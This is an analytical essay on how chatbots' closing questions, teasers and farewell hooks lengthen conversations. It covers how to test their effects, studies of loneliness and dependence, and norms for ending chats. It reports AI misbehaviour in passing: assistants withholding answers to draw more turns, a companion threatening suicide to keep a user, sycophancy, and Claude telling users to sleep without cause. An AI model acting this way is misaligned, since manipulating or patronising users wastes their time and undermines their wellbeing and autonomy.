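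*The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023) shows how easily such a test can mislead. Its Alexa assistant offered fun facts during tasks. Users who accepted at least one rated the conversation 3.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for a version that never offered any. But users who accepted may have been enjoying themselves already, and those who didn't accept gave only 3.55. Comparing everyone who had the feature with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. The averages were then 3.83 and 3.62, a gain of 0.21 points, which is about two thirds of the apparent gain of 0.32.

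### Removing the closing lines

A company could also use the test suggested earlier for return rates to measure how much unnecessary closing lines lengthen conversations. The test deletes these lines for a random half of users, so a classifier would have to find them before the user sees each reply. The classifier should also run for the other half, without deleting anything, so that both groups wait equally long.

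The company should randomise users rather than individual replies, because someone who sees offers after some answers may start to expect them after others, and because return rates are measured per person. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) uses a different design, in which an assistant asks three, five or seven follow-up questions before it answers. This can help show how people feel about longer conversations, but not how many extra turns a closing line would draw, because the researchers fixed the number of questions.

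Another weakness of deletion is that removing a teaser leaves the answer incomplete. If the assistant writes "350 °F. One small detail ruins most converted recipes" and the software removes the second sentence, the session becomes shorter, but the user still doesn't get the fan setting. A third group should therefore receive a rewritten reply that includes the missing detail. Comparing this group with the deletion group would separate the effect of the teaser from the effect of the incomplete answer.

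To learn whether the deleted lines were useful, the company should also measure task completion and return rate. If sessions become shorter but people finish as many tasks and return as often, the moves mostly added turns that users could do without. If task completion falls, some offers were probably helping people get what they came for. The return rate could also rise as sessions get shorter. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the users who had the longest sessions with the chatbot Zo tended to have fewer sessions. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to measure both session length and return rate.

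### How many users the test needs

The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

Session lengths vary a lot, so suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean. To detect a 5 percent change, the ratio in brackets is 1.5 / 0.05 = 30, and n is 16 × 900 = 14,400 users per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of users:

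| Change in average session length | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 900 |
| 10% | 3,600 |
| 5% | 14,400 |
| 2% | 90,000 |
| 1% | 360,000 |

In a simple model where every reply has the same chance of drawing another message, average conversation length drops by 5 percent when that chance falls from 30 to about 26 percent. Closing offers could plausibly have an effect of that size. A company with 100 million weekly users serves 28,800 different people in about three minutes.

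Under the same assumption, the 37 percent increase from interesting facts would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 8 to 66 percent. With roughly 900 conversations per group, the Alquist test would have a margin of about 14 percent, so it could easily have missed a 5 or 10 percent increase.

Return rate and task completion need their own calculations. If 30 percent of users normally come back the next day, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 33,600 users per group. If users normally complete 80 percent of tasks, and each user contributes one task, detecting the same change takes about 25,600. A company that wanted to rule out small losses on both should plan for more than 14,400.

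The test would need even more users if many of them never received a move to delete. If only half received one, the average effect would be half as large and the test would need four times as many users. The company can avoid most of this increase by analysing only users who had at least one reply with a deletable line, and counting what they did from that reply onwards. The comparison stays fair because the classifier flags the first such line in the same way for both groups.

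Records from before the test can also reduce the number of users needed. If users' average session length in the previous month correlates at 0.7 with their average during the test, adjusting for it removes 49 percent of the variance. The number required then falls from 14,400 to about 7,300 per group.

Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that hides closing lines in alternate weeks, so that each volunteer serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between weeks is 0.7, about 4,300 volunteers in total could be enough to detect a 5 percent change. But people who install such an extension probably dislike closing lines more than most and may already ignore them, so the result could understate the effect on everyone else.

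## Whether longer conversations are good for users

People who spend more time with chatbots tend to be lonelier, but no trial has shown that longer conversations cause loneliness. Several trials have varied a chatbot's voice, warmth or flattery and then measured wellbeing, and one kept people away from AI for two weeks. No published study appears to have randomised whether a chatbot ends its replies with questions, offers or teasers and then measured wellbeing over time. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come closest, but they recorded people's feelings straight after the chat.

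### What a long session can mean

A company that measures only session length can't tell whether a long conversation was good for the user. Suppose three people each exchange thirty messages with an assistant about a cake. One is planning a three-tier wedding cake and needs every message. Another has to keep correcting wrong answers. The third finished the recipe an hour ago but has stayed up well past bedtime replying to the assistant's teasers.

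*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) gives an example of people spending longer with a tool because it worked poorly. In a randomised experiment, people looked for a live event using filters, a chat assistant or both. Those with only the chat assistant searched for longer and were less satisfied with both the search and the event they chose. They valued that event at $24.97 on average, compared with $27.93 for people with filters and $30.44 for people with both.

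More use can also go with better results. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, for four weeks. People who used Ash for more days, sessions and minutes were functioning better in week 4, after adjustment for how well they were functioning at the start. The number of messages they sent didn't predict how well they functioned. The link with use was weak, accounting for 0.6 to 2.2 percent of the remaining variation. The study had no control group, and people who felt better may have kept using the app for that reason. Slingshot AI staff also worked on the research.

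Less time is not always a good sign either. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had seen no questions. They also spent less time than the other group on responses that contained errors, and might have caught a mistake if they had spent longer.

### How engagement can rise while value falls

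Even a company that wants to please its users can waste their time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have eaten them without thinking and now hope the host will move the bowl.

The main assumption Kleinberg and his co-authors make is that a person has two sets of preferences. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of the person, while a reflective self compares that with other ways to spend the time. The impulsive self acts first, and the reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self has lost interest. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

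They wrote the model for feeds of posts and videos, but it also works for a series of replies. It needs four numbers:

- *v* is the value of each reply while the user still wants something from the conversation.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that the user still wants something.
- *p* is the chance that a reply pulls the user into another turn regardless. The paper calls this "moreishness".

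The useful part of the session lasts 1 / (1 − q) replies on average. After that, the user gains nothing more but continues for as long as each reply pulls them on. This adds p + p² + p³ + …, or p / (1 − p), wasted replies, and each costs the user *W*. The averages are therefore:

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75, and the company gradually makes its closing lines harder to resist:

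| Pull of each reply (*p*) | Average replies | Wasted replies | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | None | 0, because the user stays away |

A company that looked only at session length would approve every change that helped raise the average from 4 replies to 8. If the assistant then pushed slightly harder to keep the conversation going, the user would quit altogether, and the company could not have predicted this from the earlier session lengths.

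A change that benefits users can produce the same figures. If the company removed the pull entirely but kept its replies useful for longer, raising *q* to 6/7, the average session would also last 7 replies, but the user would gain 7 instead of 1.

Pull and value can also rise together. Suppose a livelier style increases *p* and adds the same amount to *v*. The user's gain then rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. At the *p* that maximises session length, about 0.88, sessions average 11.5 replies and the user's gain is zero.

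The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that people can predict the value of a visit and stay away when it is negative. Real users may take much longer to notice that their visits aren't worthwhile. Someone who depends on an assistant for work also has more to lose by quitting, so the company can waste more of their time before they leave. If *v* is 3 instead of 2, the user will put up with 8 wasted replies per session instead of 4. On the other hand, *p* may be lower for chatbots than for feeds, since users have to type to continue.

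One could also object that people don't always judge a conversation better on reflection. Someone who thinks every idle evening is wasted may be too hard on a chat they enjoyed.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly gave each person text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more emotionally engaging voice, and assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topics, making nine conditions.

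The outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). The last three columns show how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, adjusted for starting scores and time spent. Negative numbers are better.

| Version | Minutes per day | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
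|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The differences are small, and adjusting for time spent makes them hard to interpret because the version affected how long people talked. Five minutes a day was below average for people using the engaging voice but above average for people who typed. Comparing people at that level of use therefore compares lighter users of one version with heavier users of the other, who may differ in other ways despite the randomisation.

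People used the engaging voice 42 percent longer than text. Adjusting for usage time would also hide any harm from those extra minutes, because it compares people with equal minutes.

The results for topics have the same problem. With time held constant, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but they were less dependent on the chatbot and showed less problematic use.

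People who used ChatGPT more each day finished the month-long study lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use caused those outcomes. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also given them more to talk to ChatGPT about. Adjusting for how lonely they were on the first day wouldn't account for that.

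The trial can't show much about people who chat for hours, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Across all conditions, people became slightly less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,539 people joined the trial, so fewer than four in ten finished it. It also divides those who finished into ten groups by total usage time. Socialising fell and dependence rose significantly in the groups with the most use. The most common condition in the top group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, so the assigned version may have influenced who became a heavy user.

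Phang and colleagues also used software to classify more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice mode users. Even among the heavy users, most showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection in almost none of their conversations, though a few showed them in more than half. Over three months, most heavy users changed little, but a small group showed these signs more often and another showed them less often.

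An average across all users could easily miss harm to such a small group. But these data can't show whether ChatGPT caused the heavy emotional use or people turned to it because of something else in their lives. The software could recognise personal questions from ChatGPT, but the trial didn't separately vary how often ChatGPT asked them.

### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept conversation time roughly constant. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomised how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed life experience and showed interest in the user. The researchers made the chatbot warmer by adding a set of numbers, called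 a steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it wrote, and colder by subtracting the same numbers.

People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the warmer versions significantly more helpful. Even so, the warmer versions left them about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. For roughly every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

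After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. Because the researchers randomised warmth, they could attribute the attachment to it. But the fixed schedule prevented a warm chatbot from extending conversations, so the trial didn't test the effects of longer ones.

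The topic did have a small effect. People who discussed emotional subjects finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with them, the politics group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed, which suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm. This comparison is less certain because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

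The warmer chatbot's advantage in engagement shrank over time, but raters in preference training usually compare replies after a single encounter, when that advantage is greatest. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent did. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who did not. If users of ordinary apps behave the same way, farewell hooks reach the most attached users most often.

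Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested agreement instead of warmth. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI conversations. Those with the agreeing AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent just as much time with other people. All the AI groups followed the same schedule, so the difference doesn't come from people choosing how often to talk. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes it weaker evidence than a main outcome.

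In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions and said which one they would most want to continue talking to. The agreeing AI was the most popular, with 54.6 percent choosing it. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice. A company that rewarded continued conversation would probably have picked the agreeing version too.

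### Two weeks without AI

One trial randomised how much people used AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group's. Its members also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their working time, emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

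Some participants asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as asking their family for recipes. That suggests even a perfect one-line answer from an AI can reduce users' contact with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT about the oven may phone a parent, and they may keep talking after the question is answered.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 for the others. In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group. All participants had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may exclude the people who depend on it most.

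How much people used AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping. One would expect heavier users to benefit more if longer use were the main cause of loneliness. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may be because AI had become a bigger part of their routines. The trial can't show whether shorter conversations would have helped, because it took away useful answers along with every closing line.

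*Living with AI Companions* (2026) fits the idea that chatbots can replace human company, but its evidence is weaker. It surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained AI companionship was associated with less contact with people, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants took the second survey, and people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to AI companions for that reason.

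Other trials have found benefits from AI. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who got the wellbeing app Flourish scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings after six weeks than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster. The app encourages people to do things with others, such as expressing gratitude.

Some benefits don't need much conversation. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single chatbot session reduced distress a week later, compared with only filling in questionnaires. The advantage was smaller after a month. Users' most common suggestions included shorter replies and fewer questions in each turn.

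### What people say keeps them talking

Trials can miss people who are already in trouble, so first-person accounts are useful. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from people who described their chatbot use as addictive. In 125 cases, they were absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. In another 86, they were attached to a chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist. Only 13 cases involved a "rabbit hole" of endless questions, the type closest to ordinary use of an assistant.

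The groups were all attracted to getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Role-players could escape their problems and customise every story. People with AI companions valued intimacy and constant agreement, and many were lonely. Those in the "rabbit hole" group liked getting information immediately. One person found the idea of going back to Google unsettling because blog posts took so long to get to the point.

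Closing questions are not among the design features that Shen and colleagues identified. This is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because someone who has said yes to ten teasers may forget them and remember only the fascinating topic.

Companion users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended every turn with a question. One man said he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. His companion then asked him to describe the new feeling too, and added, "I've got all the time for you." When another participant left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone. This gave him a reason to return, though it didn't delay his leaving.

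These accounts help explain how people get stuck, but they can't show how common the problem is. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", so their sample would include few people who happily chat for hours. The posts contain no clinical diagnoses, and the writers may be wrong about what caused their problems. Some had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they used a chatbot.

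The posts also suggest that session length is a flawed warning sign. Some people spent more time with chatbots as their use grew, but a more prominent change was that they opened more chats and used chatbots for more purposes. Someone with twelve short sessions a day could look healthier by this measure than someone with a single long session.

### Better measures than session length

Benchmarks such as HumaneBench and ImpactBench score a model's behaviour, which is different from measuring its effects on people. MIT Media Lab calls linking ImpactBench scores to real outcomes "an essential next step". At least five measures could help, and each would miss something:

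| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Failed answers, and answers in instalments if it also counts turns | Time wasted after the task, and chats that have no task |
| Regret a day later | Time the user wishes they had spent differently | Harm the user hasn't noticed |
| Willingness to have had the last five turns removed | A session that went on too long | Wasted turns earlier on, and slow effects |
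| Displacement of sleep or company | Costs outside the conversation | Worse sleep or company for the same number of hours |
| Wellbeing after weeks | Lasting benefit or harm | Small effects, and the cause unless the trial is randomised |

**Task completion** has to include correctness, since people may accept a wrong answer quickly. It is also a poor measure when the same worry keeps returning. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years. An answer could reassure the writer but still leave them wanting another check, so each request would count as complete even though the checking continued. The paper proposes looking at later episodes to see whether the person has stopped checking.

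Regret is a suitable measure for conversations that drift. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes it as a comparison between what people got and what they could have had. In earlier social media research that the paper cites, people seldom regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling. Most of the sessions they regretted had begun with a purpose and then become mindless. A chat that starts with a question about oven temperature and has turned to trivia an hour later would fit that pattern.

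The wording and timing of a question about regret matter. Someone can regret a decision they discussed with an assistant without regretting the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for regret in real chat logs, counts it only when the user connects it to the AI's influence. "Do you wish you had stopped sooner?" would be a better question than "Do you have any regrets?" People also tend to feel more regret about what they did in the short term, but more about what they didn't do as time passes. Users asked the next day may therefore report regretting a late night with a chatbot, but not a year of not calling friends.

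**Removing the last five turns** comes closest to counting the wasted replies in the Kleinberg model. The company could show users the end of a conversation the next day and ask whether they would give up those turns to get the time back. But five is arbitrary. In the example with 7 replies, 3 were wasted on average, so removing five would also remove two useful ones. It would be better to let users mark where they wish the conversation had ended.

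This measure can also miss teasers. If the assistant held back the fan setting until the last turn, the user would want to keep that turn because it contains part of the answer. The company should therefore also check whether anything in the later replies belonged in the first one.

**Displacement** depends on what the person would otherwise have been doing. Half an hour with a chatbot on a train may displace nothing important, but at one in the morning it takes the place of sleep. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people became less satisfied with their social contact without spending less time with others, so counting hours isn't enough. None of the four large trials of voice, warmth, agreement or a break from AI lists sleep among its main outcomes.

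**Wellbeing after weeks** matters most but needs by far the largest trial. Removing AI altogether changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If deleting unnecessary closing lines had a tenth of that effect, detecting it would take about 160,000 users per group by the formula used for session length, or about 58,000 if users' scores before and after correlate at 0.8. Detecting a drop in the share of users with next-day regret from 20 to 18 percent would take about 6,400 per group.

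A company that ran the removal experiment could ask everyone about regret the next day and send a short loneliness questionnaire after a month. It should report the results for its heaviest users separately, choosing them by their use before the experiment. If it chose them by use during the experiment, the closing lines could affect who counted as a heavy user, and the comparison would have the same flaw as the time adjustment in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

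## What a good ending to a conversation looks like

Two people have to cooperate to end a conversation, and it seldom ends when both of them want it to. Ending is easier with an assistant, because the assistant never needs to leave and the user can leave at any time. For most requests, a good ending means answering the question and then not getting in the user's way, but learners and people in distress need something more.

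### How people end a conversation

Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, studied recordings of everyday conversations, many of them phone calls. They began by asking how a conversation can end when each time one person finishes speaking, it becomes someone else's turn. Someone who goes quiet is still in the conversation, and the other person may hear the silence as anger.

An exchange of goodbyes solves part of the problem of ending a conversation. Schegloff and Sacks call it an adjacency pair, meaning that one person's line calls for a particular kind of reply, as a question calls for an answer and an offer for acceptance or refusal. The first person to say "bye" proposes ending the conversation now, and the other says "bye" back to show that they have understood and agree. Someone who says "bye" and hangs up without waiting for a reply seems brusque.

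An abrupt goodbye gives the other person no chance to bring up something they have been waiting to mention. People therefore lead up to it with a pre-closing, such as "OK" or "We-ell" at the end of a topic. The speaker takes a turn without adding anything, and the other person can either raise a new subject or pass as well. If they answer "OK", both have shown they have nothing more to say, and the goodbyes can follow. "I gotta go" is more forceful, since it can interrupt a topic and doesn't invite a new one. Many pre-closings appeal to the other person's interests, as in "This is costing you a lot of money."

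Even then, either person can reopen the conversation. In one recording, two people had almost finished arranging a visit when one of them said, "I did wanna tell you", and broke the news of a death.

### How rarely the timing is right

Adam Mastroianni, Daniel Gilbert and two other psychologists tested whether conversations last as long as people want them to. Mastroianni describes the work in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?* In the first study, 806 people answered an online survey about their most recent conversation. Only 17 percent said it had ended when they first felt ready, while 48 percent said it had gone on too long and 34 percent had never felt ready to stop. According to Loughborough University, 88 percent of the conversations were between people who had known each other for at least a year.

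In the second study, the researchers paired up 366 people in a laboratory and told them to talk for anywhere between 1 and 45 minutes. Everyone had to stay for the full hour, so nobody could go home early by ending the conversation. After 45 minutes, 57 of the 183 pairs were still talking and the researchers stopped them. Of the pairs who ended their own conversations, about 2 percent stopped when both people wanted to, and 30 percent when at least one did.

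Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports that these participants wanted, on average, almost one more minute. This average is misleading because it combines people who wanted much less time with people who wanted much more. For a typical participant, the conversation ended about seven minutes earlier or later than they wanted.

Mastroianni gives two reasons. Partners wanted to end the conversation at different times, about ten minutes apart on average. They also hid when they wanted to stop, so people's guesses about their partner's preferred ending were off by about nine minutes.

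Schroeder (2021) raises two objections in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*. The wish to leave might pass, and someone who leaves early might have gained more by staying. Mastroianni's team checked the first in a further study, where 91 percent of those who had felt ready to leave said the feeling had lasted until the end. The second is harder to rule out, because people can't judge the part of a conversation they never had. But participants who thought their conversation was too short were just as happy as those who thought it was the right length, and both groups were happier than those who thought it was too long. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that stopping slightly early is a smaller mistake than talking too long.

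### What carries over to a machine

An assistant has no preference about when a conversation ends, so it doesn't have to compromise with the user. It still can't tell when the user wants to stop, but this matters less because the user can close the window at any time. A 2021 article in The Conversation replying to the study treated the mistimed endings as a good sign, because people were cooperating until they could part without offending each other. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, so a user who keeps talking out of politeness gives up time for nothing.

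A text chat resembles what Schegloff and Sacks call a "continuing state of incipient talk", their term for the situation of people who share a living room, an office or a car and can stop talking and start again without greetings or goodbyes. A user can likewise return to a chat after three hours and ask about something else. A reply can therefore stop after the answer without seeming abrupt, as sudden silence on the phone would. Voice mode is closer to a phone call, so a short sign-off may be more useful there.

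People probably bring their usual conversational politeness to AI assistants, so a closing question can make leaving feel rude. A reply that ends with a statement works roughly like "OK" between people, and leaves the user free to raise something new or go.

Assistants also shouldn't copy every part of a human closing. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) lists what people often add once they have agreed to stop, including summaries, good wishes and statements about future contact. A summary helps after an hour of planning. But "We should talk about this next time" is ordinary courtesy only when a friend says it. *EUDAIMONIA* counts it as an engagement hook from an assistant because it gives the user a reason to return.

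### Norms and cases that test them

**Answer fully before offering more.** Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) describes Lila Shroff's chat about a headache, in which ChatGPT kept offering techniques that were each supposedly quicker than the last. ChatGPT should have included the quickest one in its first reply. This is harder with a question like "How do pensions work?", because a full answer could run to many pages. In that case, the assistant can explain the main points and name what it has left out, such as the tax on early withdrawals.

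An assistant should ask only what the task needs. Suppose a tenant wants a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler. The letter needs the date the boiler failed, but the assistant can leave a blank for it and write the rest immediately. The assistant should first ask whether the tenant wants a repair or wants to end the lease, because the answer changes the whole letter. It doesn't need to ask how long the tenant has disliked the landlord, since the letter doesn't depend on that.

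**A good ending contains at most one specific offer, and only if the user would probably accept it.** If an offer takes 3 seconds to read, and accepting it saves the user 15 seconds of working out and typing the request, it saves time on average only when more than 20 percent of users accept. "Probably" is a stricter standard, which makes some allowance for people accepting offers they don't need. A second offer takes just as long to read and is usually less likely to be what the user wants.

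*Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a failure that limiting assistants to one offer wouldn't prevent. PITCH, a chatbot for planning the day, pressed people to schedule focused work when they were busy or ill, in one case despite a migraine. One reply suggested blocking out time "later when you're feeling better". That is a single, specific offer, but it still served PITCH's preset goal instead of the user's needs. Once a user has declined an offer, the assistant should drop it instead of rewording it.

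**An assistant that holds something back should say what it is.** The EUDAIMONIA test treats withholding information "that could be given at once" as a fault, but sometimes an assistant should wait. For example, someone who asks about a serious diagnosis may not want to see survival rates. If the assistant says "I've left out survival rates. Would you like them?", the person knows what is missing and can choose. Saying "There's one thing most patients don't know about this diagnosis" would be cruel, because it hints at information without saying what it is. An assistant can also hold back plot spoilers and crossword hints if the user knows they are available on request.

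The assistant should treat a goodbye as final and reply with a short one, such as "Bye, enjoy the cake." If it notices then that it gave the wrong oven temperature, it should put the correction in the same message. People do this too, often starting with "by the way" to show that they know it is late for something new. A farewell hook starts in a similar way ("before you go, one more thing") but doesn't say what the thing is. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a much worse case, in which an AI companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

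It isn't always clear whether the user is leaving. A cook who writes "OK, thanks" may be finished or may just be turning to the oven. The assistant should treat the message as a goodbye, because wrongly ending the conversation does less harm than wrongly extending it. A cook who still needs help can send another message, while an unwanted continuation delays someone who wanted to go.

### The case for follow-ups

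Novices often don't know what to ask. Someone settling a parent's estate for the first time may ask how to close a bank account without knowing that the estate might owe tax. An assistant that offers a checklist of the remaining steps helps them more than one that answers only the literal question. But if a tax deadline is next week, the assistant should include it in the answer, because an offer is easy to skip.

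Tutors have a good reason to hold back answers. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that deliberately made people do more of the work. One of them, Elenchus, replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises. Another made users draft their own response before it replied. Twenty-four people completed short writing tasks with these chatbots and an ordinary one. All six took longer and felt like more work than the ordinary one, but also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Effects on memory were less consistent.

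Elenchus would score very badly on turns to completion because it never completes the request, but that doesn't make its questions hooks. Chen and Gero found that the same constraint could help or obstruct people depending on their goals, so consent matters a great deal. A student who has chosen to practise may want ten questions in a row, but may not want them when an essay is due in twenty minutes, and should be able to switch them off.

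Clinicians also have to probe. A doctor who hears "my chest hurts" needs to ask when the pain started and whether it spreads, even if the patient only wanted to know which painkiller to take. These questions fit the norm of asking only what the task needs, as long as we take the task to be keeping the patient safe.

Simply stopping can also feel cold or leave someone unsure whom to ask for help. *Advance care planning with older Norwegian adults in their homes* describes how physicians ended conversations with older patients about future care. The physicians marked a clear transition, explained where to find the written summary, told patients to contact the local health workers first, and said they would visit again when necessary. An assistant can't visit, but it can explain what would change its advice and whom to call.

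The norms therefore need different settings for different uses:

| Setting | Questions | Offers | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | Only if the answer could otherwise be wrong | Usually none | Stop after the answer |
| Long project | Early, and together where possible | The next step in the plan | Sum up what is done and what remains |
| Tutoring | Many, if the learner has agreed | Another hint or the full answer | Stop when the learner can do the task or has had enough |
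| Health worry | Enough to judge how urgent it is | Named information the user may not want yet | Say what to watch for and whom to contact |
| Companion chat | Open questions are welcome | Rarely needed | Return the goodbye without guilt or suspense |
| Crisis | Safety, and what makes it hard to get help | Practical help in reaching a person | Don't be the one to leave |

The EUDAIMONIA test makes an exception for users who have asked for a chatty friend or companion. The exception seems right for open questions and warmth, but it shouldn't cover guilt or cliffhangers, because a user who wants company may still want to be able to leave easily.

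### When an assistant tells the user to stop

An assistant should suggest a stop only when there is a sign of harm. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude drew complaints for telling users to go to sleep without such a sign. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people on Reddit had described these messages. Claude told one person to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", and another said it often sent them to bed at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the messages thoughtful, but others didn't, including a programmer whose complaint about "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" appears in PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026).

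Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Nobody has established the cause. Experts suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may be repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or wrapping up because the conversation is near the limit of what it can process.

Schegloff and Sacks note that "why don't you lie down and take a nap" can be a way to end a conversation, and that the other person hears it as one because of where it comes in the conversation. This fits the training data explanation. Claude may have learned such lines as closing formulas and may use them when a task seems finished, whatever the hour. Anthropic could check this by counting how often the messages follow completed tasks and how often they follow signs of tiredness.

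The best argument for suggesting a stop is that some people want to leave but find it hard to. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers recognised their overuse, and others wanted to disengage but struggled to. An assistant that always has another interesting reply makes stopping harder, and it is also making a choice if it doesn't mention that a session has lasted six hours.

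Telling users to go to bed can be paternalistic, because adults can decide that for themselves. This objection is stronger when the assistant doesn't know the user's time zone, whether they work nights, or whether they have just taken a two-hour break. Suppose that 2 percent of long late-night sessions are compulsive, and that a detector catches 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Only about 14 percent of the flagged sessions would then be compulsive, so the assistant would be wrong about roughly six people in every seven. A single mild sentence might still be worth the annoyance, but refusing to continue would not be.

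An essay in UX Magazine objects to the "long conversation reminder" that Claude received in long chats. Users could see in Claude's displayed reasoning that it had instructions to stop acknowledging their ideas as valuable. The essay calls this "dehumanizing surveillance" and argues that such mechanisms should be hidden from users. Hiding the reminder would spare users the insult, but would also make it harder for them to object or to understand why the assistant had changed. The better criticism is that a conversation's length alone is poor evidence of a problem.

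How the assistant suggests stopping also matters. The study of teenagers advises against blunt commands and recommends natural stopping points where people can finish a thought, save their place and see what they have achieved. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) suggests asking new users whether they prefer a direct, "coach-like" style or a polite one, because people resist commands less when they expect them.

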